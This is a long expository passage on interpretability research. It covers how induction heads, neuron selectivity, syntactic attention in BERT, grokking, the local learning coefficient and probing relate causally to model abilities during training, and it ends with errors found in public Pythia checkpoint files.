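The order of events also counts against the idea that the sudden change enables abstract in-context learning. In two more pairs of runs with other seeds, the vanilla models' token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600. Target-excluded accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model and then rose in both together, so removing the sudden change did not delay the ability. Yin and Steinhardt had seen few-shot accuracy begin to rise at about the same time as induction heads, but they did not exclude correct answers from the examples, and they had eight checkpoints per model, whereas Şahin and colleagues had one every 100 steps.

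Function vector heads also developed under HAPAX, and removing them still impaired performance on abstractive tasks. They are therefore unlikely to need a stage with many strong induction heads, but they might need a weak form of induction, which HAPAX did not eliminate.

The number of runs limits how far these results generalise. The significance tests compare two particular models on many test questions, so they don't show that another pair of runs would differ in the same way. The main comparison used one seed per condition. The two extra seeds ran on different hardware with a different numerical precision, and showed the same broad trends. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights also showed these trends. In that pair, HAPAX averaged 25.2% against 23.0% in the standard version and 30.3% against 18.4% with the target excluded.

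### How one score joined two abilities

The 2022 correlation was real, but the score on which it rested measures mostly copying. The average loss at any position mixes tokens that a model could copy with tokens that it could not:

Lₜ = qₜ Cₜ + (1 − qₜ) Nₜ

Here qₜ is the share of tokens at position t that complete an earlier pair, Cₜ is the average loss on those tokens, and Nₜ is the average loss on the others. The share is larger at position 500 than at position 50 because more pairs have occurred by then.

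Suppose, with invented numbers, that copyable tokens make up 5% of tokens at position 50 and 25% at position 500, and that the loss is 4 nats on every token. The token-loss difference between the two positions is then zero. If induction heads form and reduce the loss on copyable tokens to 2 nats, the average loss falls to 3.9 nats at position 50 and 3.5 at position 500. The difference rises to 0.4, even though the model has improved only on tokens it can predict by copying.

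Şahin and colleagues found this pattern in their models. On all text, the vanilla model's score rose suddenly, while the HAPAX model's score worsened over training even as the model learned the abstractive tasks. When they recomputed the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the vanilla model's sudden rise disappeared and the two models' scores no longer differed significantly. This explanation also fits the earlier ablations, in which Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference and function vector heads more for few-shot accuracy.

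There is now stronger evidence than in 2022 that induction heads copy repeated text and that learning to copy produces the sudden change. The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models is much weaker, at least if the term means only heads that copy exact sequences.

The fuzzy version of the hypothesis has had a less decisive test. HAPAX masks only exact repetitions, so the model is still rewarded for matching similar tokens. Heads that copy whole words or concepts, which other researchers had already identified, scored about the same under HAPAX as in the vanilla model. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter variant that masked a token when it and its predecessor closely resembled an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell below the vanilla model's, to 10.9% in the standard version and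 12.8% with the target excluded. The drop could mean that fuzzy matching matters for these tasks, or only that the mask removed too much other useful training. A random mask of the same size would help separate these explanations, but the random-mask control matched only the milder version of HAPAX.

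## Neuron selectivity and syntactic attention, adjusted during training

HAPAX weakened copying by removing the reward for it. Researchers can also act on an internal property directly, with a regularizer:

total loss = task loss + λ · P

Here P measures the property in the current network, and λ sets how much it counts. Training reduces the total, so a positive λ pushes the property down, a negative λ pushes it up, and λ = 0 is ordinary training. Researchers can train networks at many values of λ to see how the outcome changes with the amount of the property, and they can change λ partway through a run. P has to change smoothly with the weights because training uses the slope of P to adjust them.

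Two groups used this method to test properties that many researchers had thought important, and got opposite results. Image classifiers performed as well or better when their neurons were much less selective for particular classes, but the language model BERT handled grammar worse when its attention heads couldn't follow grammatical relations. This difference wasn't apparent from correlations, since neither property had shown a clear positive correlation with performance.

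### Selective neurons and what happens without them

Class selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds more to one class of image, such as dogs, than to others. Neuroscientists have long studied brains by recording what single cells respond to. Researchers who study artificial networks adopted this method and often presented a selective neuron as an explanation of what the network was doing.

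Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective neurons matter more than others. They used an index adapted from neuroscience:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The index ranges from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. At 0.5, μ_max is three times μ_rest. A neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score, so the index isn't a full measure of information.

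Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time in trained networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage. Depth alone could produce a negative correlation, since later layers have more selective neurons and removing those neurons does less harm. But the correlation was also negative within early layers, though absent within later ones.

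Comparisons between networks were harder to interpret. Batch normalization, a step that rescales activations and usually improves accuracy, made neurons less selective. It also changes much else about training, so this doesn't show that lower selectivity improved accuracy. David Bau and colleagues had earlier found that networks with more concept-selective neurons were better at recognising actions in photographs. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that these networks also differed in size and depth. A bigger network has more neurons of every kind, so size could explain both the number of selective neurons and the better performance.

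Like other test-time interventions, the ablations could miss a neuron's importance because of redundancy, and they couldn't show what the network needed in order to learn. An earlier study that removed neurons in groups did find signs that selectivity was useful.

### Turning selectivity down and up

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided these problems by putting the index into the loss:

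L = L_class − α · SI_mean

L_class is the usual classification loss, and SI_mean is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer, then over layers. Because of the minus sign, a negative α suppresses selectivity and a positive α promotes it. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, where each neuron has to represent one class. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at every setting.

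The main results come from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary training produced a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was below about 0.10. A neuron with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others, and one with a selectivity of 0.12 responds about 1.3 times as strongly.

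Lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy in two other networks, but it did little harm. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, started with a selectivity of 0.22, and its accuracy did not drop significantly until selectivity had fallen to 0.07. In VGG16, an older design, reducing selectivity tenfold to 0.03 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

A network could satisfy the regularizer by spreading its selectivity across neurons. If one neuron responded to cats and another to dogs, the network could mix the two signals across both neurons. Neither would then be selective, but a weighted sum of the two could still recover each signal. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. Stronger suppression also lowered this maximum, except in the last two layers before the output, where it hardly changed. In the other layers,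 the networks had therefore lost selectivity and not just spread it across neurons.

Promoting selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly even at the weakest setting, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. In ResNet20, it also left many neurons permanently inactive, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents this, and accuracy still collapsed. They also checked whether neurons had become selective only because they were inactive for almost all images. At a setting that lowered ResNet20's accuracy by five percentage points, most neurons still responded to more than 80% of images.

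Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their evidence against necessity is stronger. Some of the damage from promoting selectivity may have been a side effect of the regularizer. Such side effects matter less for the suppression result, because a network that classifies just as well with a third of its usual selectivity evidently doesn't need the rest. The two-point gain in ResNet18 is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful, since many regularizers improve accuracy on new images by making the training data harder to memorise.

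Selectivity may matter more at the very start of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked it in ResNet-50, a larger network, trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell back over the next few. Strongly suppressing selectivity in these layers from the start (α = −20) reduced accuracy for as long as the suppression continued, but suppression that began after one epoch or later made little difference.

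Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selective neurons are necessary early in training and vestigial later. This narrows the 2020 claim, but "necessary" is too strong. Suppressing selectivity at α = −1 did no noticeable harm, even from the first step. Promoting selectivity in the first epoch, even mildly, also hurt, so a network at that stage may be sensitive to any pressure on selectivity. When they lifted the strong penalty after four epochs, accuracy recovered by about epoch 20. The early peak in selectivity probably speeds up learning, but a network can catch up without it.

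### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "ugly" to "nests", the noun it describes, and another may link "nests" to "builds", the verb it is the object of. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Earlier researchers had found such heads in trained models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads.

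To measure the structure, Chen and colleagues let each head guess which word grammar links to a given word i. The guess is the word j with the largest value of

max(A(i, j), A(j, i))

where A(i, j) is the attention from word i to word j. They select the best head for each type of relation. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which these heads guess correctly.

The outcome measure was accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Chen and colleagues hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The model gets a pair right if the correct sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

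Across 25 BERT models that differed only in seed, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss. (The paper gives R² values of −317 and −2,821. An ordinary fitted line has an R² between 0 and 1, so these figures can't be used to judge how weak the correlation was.)

Within a run, the two seemed closely connected. In three new runs, UAS jumped after about 20,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy started to climb soon afterwards, as UAS levelled off, and the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Chen and colleagues dated each onset to the sharpest upward bend in the curve, meaning the step t that maximises

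[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measured quantity and Δ is a fixed number of steps. A change in the learning rate is an unlikely explanation for the jumps, since the rate stopped rising at step 10,000 and then fell steadily. The jumps also remained when Chen and colleagues measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

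The regularized loss was

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

where L_MLM is the usual loss on hidden words and the sum runs over all pairs of words that grammar links, as identified by an automatic parser. The score γ(i, j) is the highest attention that any head pays from i to j, plus the highest that any head pays from j to i. In this formula a positive λ suppresses the structure. The table shows averages over three seeds.

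| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppression prevented the jumps in both UAS and BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues concluded that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the suppressed models still did better than chance. Their margin over chance was about 30% smaller than the ordinary model's at 100,000 steps, and about half as large at 300,000. These estimates are rough because there were only three seeds and the standard errors were as high as five percentage points.

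Promotion made UAS jump earlier, and BLiMP accuracy then rose earlier too. This is better evidence of a causal link than the order of events in ordinary runs, because the experimenters chose when the structure would form. But promotion did not clearly improve the final BLiMP score, and it made the model much worse at predicting hidden words.

In the suppressed runs, the loss started to fall quickly at around 6,000 steps, well before the drop in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies more on the general content of a longer stretch of text and less on nearby words. Consistent with this, the suppressed models improved first at predicting words from long contexts and only later from short ones, and their attention depended less on distance. For a while they also had a lower loss than the ordinary models, which suggests that syntactic attention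 normally competes with the alternative strategy.

That led Chen and colleagues to suppress the structure only briefly. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention developed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. The gain was small and had disappeared by 300,000 steps. They also chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, and choosing this way tends to exaggerate a benefit. Much longer suppression prevented the jump in UAS. Lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while the alternative strategy was forming, produced the worst models, so the timing of a regularizer change can be harmful by itself.

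### Why a cause may not correlate across seeds

If syntactic attention helps BERT with grammar, we might expect models with more of it to score higher. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* suggests that the 25 seeds may have differed too little in syntactic attention for this to show.

A simple model shows how much the amount of variation matters. Suppose that a run's score is y = βs + e, where s is the strength of the property, β is its causal effect, and e stands for everything else that differs between runs. If s and e are independent, the correlation between s and y is

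r = βσₛ / √(β²σₛ² + σₑ²)

where σₛ and σₑ are the standard deviations of s and e. Let each extra point of s add half a point to the score, and let σₑ be 3 points. If s has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.86. If it has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is only 0.16, although the causal effect is the same. With 25 runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.16 about nine times out of ten.

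A regularizer helps because it increases σₛ. It can produce models with far less of the property than changing the seed would, so it can reveal an effect that natural variation is too small to show.

A correlation can also miss a cause that matters only up to a threshold. A car needs fuel, but among cars with fuel in the tank, the amount doesn't predict their speed. Syntactic attention could work similarly if a model needs a certain amount and all 25 models had more than enough. The promoted runs fit this idea, because BLiMP accuracy started to climb before UAS reached its plateau, and extra syntactic attention brought no clear gain in the end.

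Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found a related threshold. They trained a small version of BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five seeds per size. Syntactic attention was weak on small datasets and emerged sharply over a narrow range of sizes. Seeds also differed most from one another near this range, so a correlation across seeds should be easiest to find among models trained on barely enough data for syntactic attention to emerge. Pooling models trained on different amounts of data would be a poor substitute, because the amount of data would be a confounder.

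Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model whose threshold they could calculate exactly. Below the threshold, the heads don't pick up the feature that requires them to specialise. Above it, their alignment with that feature grows gradually from zero, and errors continue to fall. This supports a sudden onset, but not the claim that any amount above the threshold is equally good. For BERT, the evidence for that claim comes mainly from the promoted runs, in which damage to the rest of the model could have hidden a benefit.

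Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, interpret the missing correlation differently, as a sign that the strength of syntactic attention does not causally explain how good a model's grammar eventually becomes. This is compatible with a threshold effect, in which syntactic attention matters only up to a certain strength. But the lack of a correlation across 25 similar models does not rule out a modest effect of strength.

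The alternative strategy may also compensate for weaker syntactic attention. The two compete, so a seed with less of one may have more of the other. If both help with grammar, the seeds' scores could be nearly equal.

### What else the regularizer might disturb

The interpretation of the BERT result assumes that the regularizer acted through syntax. In each head, the attention weights from any one word add up to 1, so a penalty on attention to some words shifts it to others. Grammatically linked words are also often next to each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to neighbouring words, which a model may use to recognise names or set phrases. BERT might need local attention in general for grammar, rather than syntactic attention specifically.

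Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention may have changed some closely related factor. They reply that the regularizer targets syntax specifically, and that BLiMP accuracy always rose after UAS did, even when they shifted the timing. The timing argument doesn't exclude local attention, because the regularizer would delay or release local and syntactic attention together.

The results do count against a simpler objection, that suppression made BERT a worse model overall. Promotion raised the loss even more than suppression did, without lowering BLiMP accuracy. After 300,000 steps of suppression, the loss was 1.76, almost the same as after 100,000 steps of ordinary training (1.77), but BLiMP accuracy was 62% instead of 74%. Suppression therefore seems to have harmed grammar more than word prediction in general.

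Aoyama and Wilcox provide some evidence that it matters which attention pattern a regularizer penalizes. They applied the syntactic penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and both UAS and BLiMP accuracy fell again. They trained other models with a penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads. They mainly studied how well a model's word probabilities predict the time people take to read each word. These predictions typically improve early in training, then stop improving or get worse. The syntactic penalty generally improved them at the end of training, while the induction-head penalty had mixed effects. The two penalties weren't closely matched, though, because the induction-head penalty used artificial sequences of repeated random tokens.

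A better control would penalize attention between words that grammar does not link. The experimenters would match each linked pair with an unlinked pair from the same text, the same distance apart and with words of similar frequency. They would also have to adjust λ until both penalties moved the same amount of attention, because heads probably attend less to unlinked pairs even without a penalty. If BLiMP accuracy fell equally under both penalties, the cause would be disrupted attention in general. A much larger fall under the syntactic penalty would support Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation. The random mask in the HAPAX experiment was a control of this type.

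Penalizing one grammatical relation at a time would be a more demanding test. If BERT uses attention between subject and verb to make them agree, suppressing that attention should mainly hurt performance on the BLiMP pairs that test agreement, while suppressing attention between adjective and noun should not affect most of those pairs. General damage to local attention would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

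## Grokking, the local learning coefficient and the order of events

In the BERT experiments, syntactic attention jumped shortly before grammar scores rose, and suppressing it kept the scores low. Many studies of training show only that an internal property changed before some behaviour did, which is not enough to conclude that the first change caused the second. The best-understood example of this sequence comes from small networks that learn to add, because researchers know what the internal property does and have also experimented with the training.

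### Grokking on modular addition

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 after a fixed limit, as on a clock. With the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 makes 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It happened consistently across seeds, architectures and other primes in place of 113.

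Nanda and colleagues then worked out how a finished network adds. It represents each number as a position on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network computes it in three steps:

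1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them with trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights compare the result with every possible c and add up the terms for the different frequencies.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the best wrong answer has a cosine of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

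Cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it. These test-time interventions are strong evidence about the finished network.

### Restricted and excluded loss

To study how the circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues split the network's computation into the part that uses the five key frequencies and the part that uses everything else. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms:

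- Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the key ones. It is low if the addition circuit works well without the rest of the network.
- Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. On the training pairs, it is low if the network can answer from memory, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the addition circuit while the memorised answers were still in place. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the memorising parts disappeared because of weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, after the circuit had formed.

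A simplified case shows how gradual changes can produce a jump. Suppose the circuit adds g points to the score of the right answer on an unseen pair, and leftover memorisation adds m points to a wrong one. The network answers correctly when g is greater than m. If g grows from 1 to 4 while m stays at 5, the answer remains wrong. If m then falls below 4 while g barely changes, the answer becomes right.

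Restricted and excluded loss are better evidence than a correlation because each value comes from an ablation, which shows how much a particular checkpoint relies on the key frequencies. But Nanda and colleagues could apply these measures to earlier checkpoints only after analysing the finished network to identify those frequencies. Any component that researchers select because it is strong at the end must have grown earlier, so the informative result is that the key-frequency component grew gradually and during the plateau.

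Someone watching the run live would not have known which of the 56 distinct frequencies to track. Even the embedding at the end of training would have been a slightly unreliable guide, because it contained a sixth strong frequency that the later layers hardly used.

### Weight decay and competing circuits

The progress measures describe how the network came to generalise, but they don't explain why it stopped relying on memorised answers that already gave perfect training accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without regularisation, which suggests that weight decay drove the change. Other researchers have tested this explanation by intervening in training.

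According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Liu and colleagues (2023) induced or eliminated grokking by controlling the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) at the start of training. They also induced it on tasks other than arithmetic. Initial weight norm therefore affects grokking, but larger starting weights also change how strongly the network responds to each update, so the experiment doesn't establish that the size of the weights matters in itself.

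Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between two circuits. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit.

On this account, whether a network memorises or learns a general rule depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so the weight norm it needs grows with the dataset, while a general rule needs about the same amount at any size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing an example takes 0.01 units of weight norm and the general rule takes 20. Memorising then takes more weight norm than the rule with 3,800 training examples (38 units), but less with 1,000 (10 units).

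Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough dataset. They observed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted and found semi-grokking, in which a network trained near the break-even dataset size generalises late and only partly. These results are more persuasive than a good fit to past training curves because the researchers used their theory to predict behaviour that nobody had reported, then produced it by changing the data.

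Weight decay does not seem to be necessary for grokking in general. Nanda and colleagues cite Thilak and colleagues (2022), who argued that grokking can occur without explicit regularisation. Thilak and colleagues attributed it to an instability in the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), which may itself act as a regulariser. Some pressure towards simpler solutions could still be necessary, but weight decay is only one source of it.

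It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which train on far more data and repeat much less of it. "Understanding AI from the Inside" cautions that researchers haven't shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers who study a language model rarely have a fully understood circuit to work backwards from. They can instead measure the local learning coefficient, λ, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism. It describes how many ways the weights can change slightly without making the loss much worse. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

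Let w* be the current weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (The full formula can include a logarithmic factor.) The coefficient is thus the rate at which the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. A model with two weights shows how it works:

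| Loss above the minimum | λ | Factor by which the volume shrinks if ε becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 100 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | 10 |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 1/4 | 3.2 |

In ordinary cases, each weight that matters adds one half to the coefficient. A weight that has no effect adds nothing, and one whose effect is very flat near the minimum adds less than one half. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler solution in this sense. Unlike sharpness, which measures curvature, the coefficient can distinguish w₁⁴ from w₁⁶, both of which have zero curvature at the minimum.

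Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from w*, they take many small steps that combine random noise, a pull towards lower loss and a pull back towards w*. They then calculate

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The formula follows from the definition. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the amount of volume at exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling visits these weights with a probability proportional to e^(−nβε), and the average of ε under the combined distribution is λ / nβ. If nβ is 1,000 and the samples have an average loss 0.05 above the starting point, the estimate is 50.

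The estimate can depend on β, the step size and the strength of the pull back toward w*, so researchers need to keep these fixed when they compare checkpoints. The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true partway through training.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of transformers. According to "Understanding AI from the Inside", it changed when recognisable events occurred in the models' development, such as attention heads taking on specialised roles. This makes the coefficient useful for finding moments in a training run worth examining more closely.

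When the coefficient changes as a new stage begins, the timing is only weak evidence that the change causes the stage. The coefficient summarises the loss around the current weights, so a new circuit can change it by altering how the weights affect the loss. Unlike a single attention pattern, the coefficient is also hard to intervene on by itself.

### Prediction after the fact

"Understanding AI from the Inside" concludes that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective, because researchers detect a change after training and match it to an event they already know about. It found no demonstration that the coefficient can predict a transition before it happens. The survey reaches nearly the same conclusion about all internal warning signs, including progress measures.

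Retrospective studies tend to overstate how well a warning sign works because they start from runs in which the event occurred. Suppose a property rises before all ten known transitions, but also in 90 runs without a transition. It would look like a perfect predictor in a study of only the transitions, even though nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. A prospective test would fix the measure and the alarm threshold in advance, apply them to new runs during training, and count both false alarms and missed events.

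Some predictions have worked without measuring any internal property of the model. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used that to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Predictions of how an individual run will end can come too late to be useful. According to Pythia Paths, an online guide to the Pythia models, the maps of training phases in the *PolyPythias* study became strongly predictive only around step 120,000 of 143,000.

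### A temporary mechanism

A measure derived from the finished circuit can also miss a different mechanism that was active earlier. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports such a case in Pythia. The models were given sentences such as "When Ann and Tom got home, Tom gave a key to" and had to rank Ann, the name that occurs once, above Tom as the next word.

Early in training, the models began to choose the wrong name more often than the right one. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly in only 32% of cases, although its overall loss was still falling. It later reached almost perfect accuracy. In nine further runs with a different seed, data order or starting weights, accuracy also dropped below 50%.

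Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's activations at the second "Tom" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. They measured the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one. The replacement raised this difference by 0.95 points at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.12 points in the finished model. Random activations of equal size had nearly the same effects. The information at that position was therefore harmful at step 2,000 but essential by the end of training.

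The early errors came partly from heads that copied the repeated name to the output. Removing the prompt-specific part of these heads' output improved the difference at that stage. The finished 160-million-weight model also had a head that lowered the repeated name's score. At step 2,000, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. A progress measure based on this head would have been close to zero at that step, and would not have shown that other heads were pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

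The suppressing head grew during the recovery, but that alone is only a correlation, so Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's weights into the early checkpoint. In models of three sizes, this produced 35 to 68% of the improvement that the model would have made by the end of training. The result is good evidence that the head's development contributed to the recovery. Because the improvement was only partial, either other changes also mattered or the mature head depends on other parts of the model that had not yet formed.

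### Readable directions that do not steer

A particularly common early internal property is information that researchers can read from a model's activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a binary variable from the activations. The probe finds a direction along which the activations differ between the variable's two values. Researchers can then add this direction to the activations to steer the model and check whether its answer changes.

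*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading and steering during training. Xun preregistered the measures and decision rules before collecting the main data. The study covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints each, on four types of task.

The probes worked almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The models' own answers improved much later. The AUROC of the largest model's answer scores rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end of training.

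To test the probe's direction, Xun added it to the activations and measured the change in the score of the right answer relative to its strongest competitor. Xun compared this effect e with the effects of random directions of the same length:

z = (e − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, so steering had no detectable effect. It helped in one case, the largest model at step 8,000, but the effect was gone by step 16,000. It made the answers worse in four cases, all at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

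Chance alone would put about two of 48 values outside this range, so the single positive result means little. The early harm is more credible because all 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 were negative, including those too small to count individually. These values aren't fully independent, though, because the models trained on similar data and faced the same tasks.

A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose two activations, u and v, carry the same information, but v carries it with less noise. The probe will rely mainly on v, but if the model's later layers use only u, changing v won't affect the answer. The probe can therefore show that the information was present before the ability appeared without finding the direction the model uses to answer.

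A probe's ability to read a variable at step 1,000 may not depend on the network's training. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so a probe might recover the variable from wording that the prompts happen to share. Testing the probes at step 0 would show how much of their accuracy came from training, but Xun's first checkpoint was step 1,000.

The absence of an effect is also weaker evidence in the larger models. A random direction typically had an effect of 0.029 points in the model with 6.9 billion weights and 0.033 in the largest one, while the biggest average steering effect in any model was 0.016. Xun tried several steering strengths and the effect stayed flat, so it is less likely that the steering was too weak. Still, the results cover only one direction at one place in the network, and they don't imply that a model's internals have no influence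 early in training. Dahiya and Blondin produced large effects at step 2,000 by replacing whole activations, though on a different task.

The preregistration supports the individual measurements more than the overall account. Xun had planned two tests of when steering becomes effective, one across model sizes and one across training, and both were inconclusive. Xun described reading, answering and steering as three separate developments only afterwards. Xun also reports that reading came first in all 11 cases with a clear order, but these cases were selected because their milestones followed the expected sequence, so the figure adds little. A replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction, but it counted as weak under the preregistered rules.

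### Corrupted checkpoints

Evidence about the order of events depends on each checkpoint file holding the weights from the training step on its label. Xun compared the files' hashes, short codes that differ if the contents differ, and found that some public checkpoints of Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model had different labels but identical weights. Xun then switched to a version that passed this check. The results for steps 64,000 and 143,000 differ, as they should if the weights differ.

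*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (William Li, 2026) confirmed that these files were faulty by examining five generations of the model's public files. In the newest standard version, two file formats had the same weights at every step, almost identical to those of a finished model. A third format had the weights of the sister model, which was supposed to have trained on data without duplicates. Li also found convincing but not conclusive evidence that the sister model had trained on the standard data.

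EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, was repairing the files when William Li wrote. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) later reported a different pattern of errors, which the repairs may explain. The files labeled 54,000 to 64,000 contained the weights from step 143,000. In a study using those files, every internal property and every ability would appear to jump to its final value at step 54,000 and revert at step 65,000. The changes would coincide perfectly because of a confounder, the labeling error.

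Other model sizes have problems too. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the 1-billion-weight model's checkpoint at step 116,000 appears to come from a different run, since the checkpoints on either side closely resemble each other but not it. Pythia Paths reports that until February 2026 the standard names of the two smallest models, with 14 and 31 million weights, pointed to versions trained on deduplicated data. The original runs of these sizes in "PolyPythias" therefore differed from the nine added runs in training data as well as seed.

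### What an earlier change can establish

If an internal property changes before a behaviour does, the later change in behaviour can't have caused it, but we can only establish that order if both measurements are sensitive enough. For example, accuracy may stay at zero while the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, so the internal property can seem to change first when the behaviour was already improving. In grokking, the loss on test pairs also stayed high during the plateau, so the delay is not just a result of measuring accuracy. The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely we can order the changes, as it did for the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

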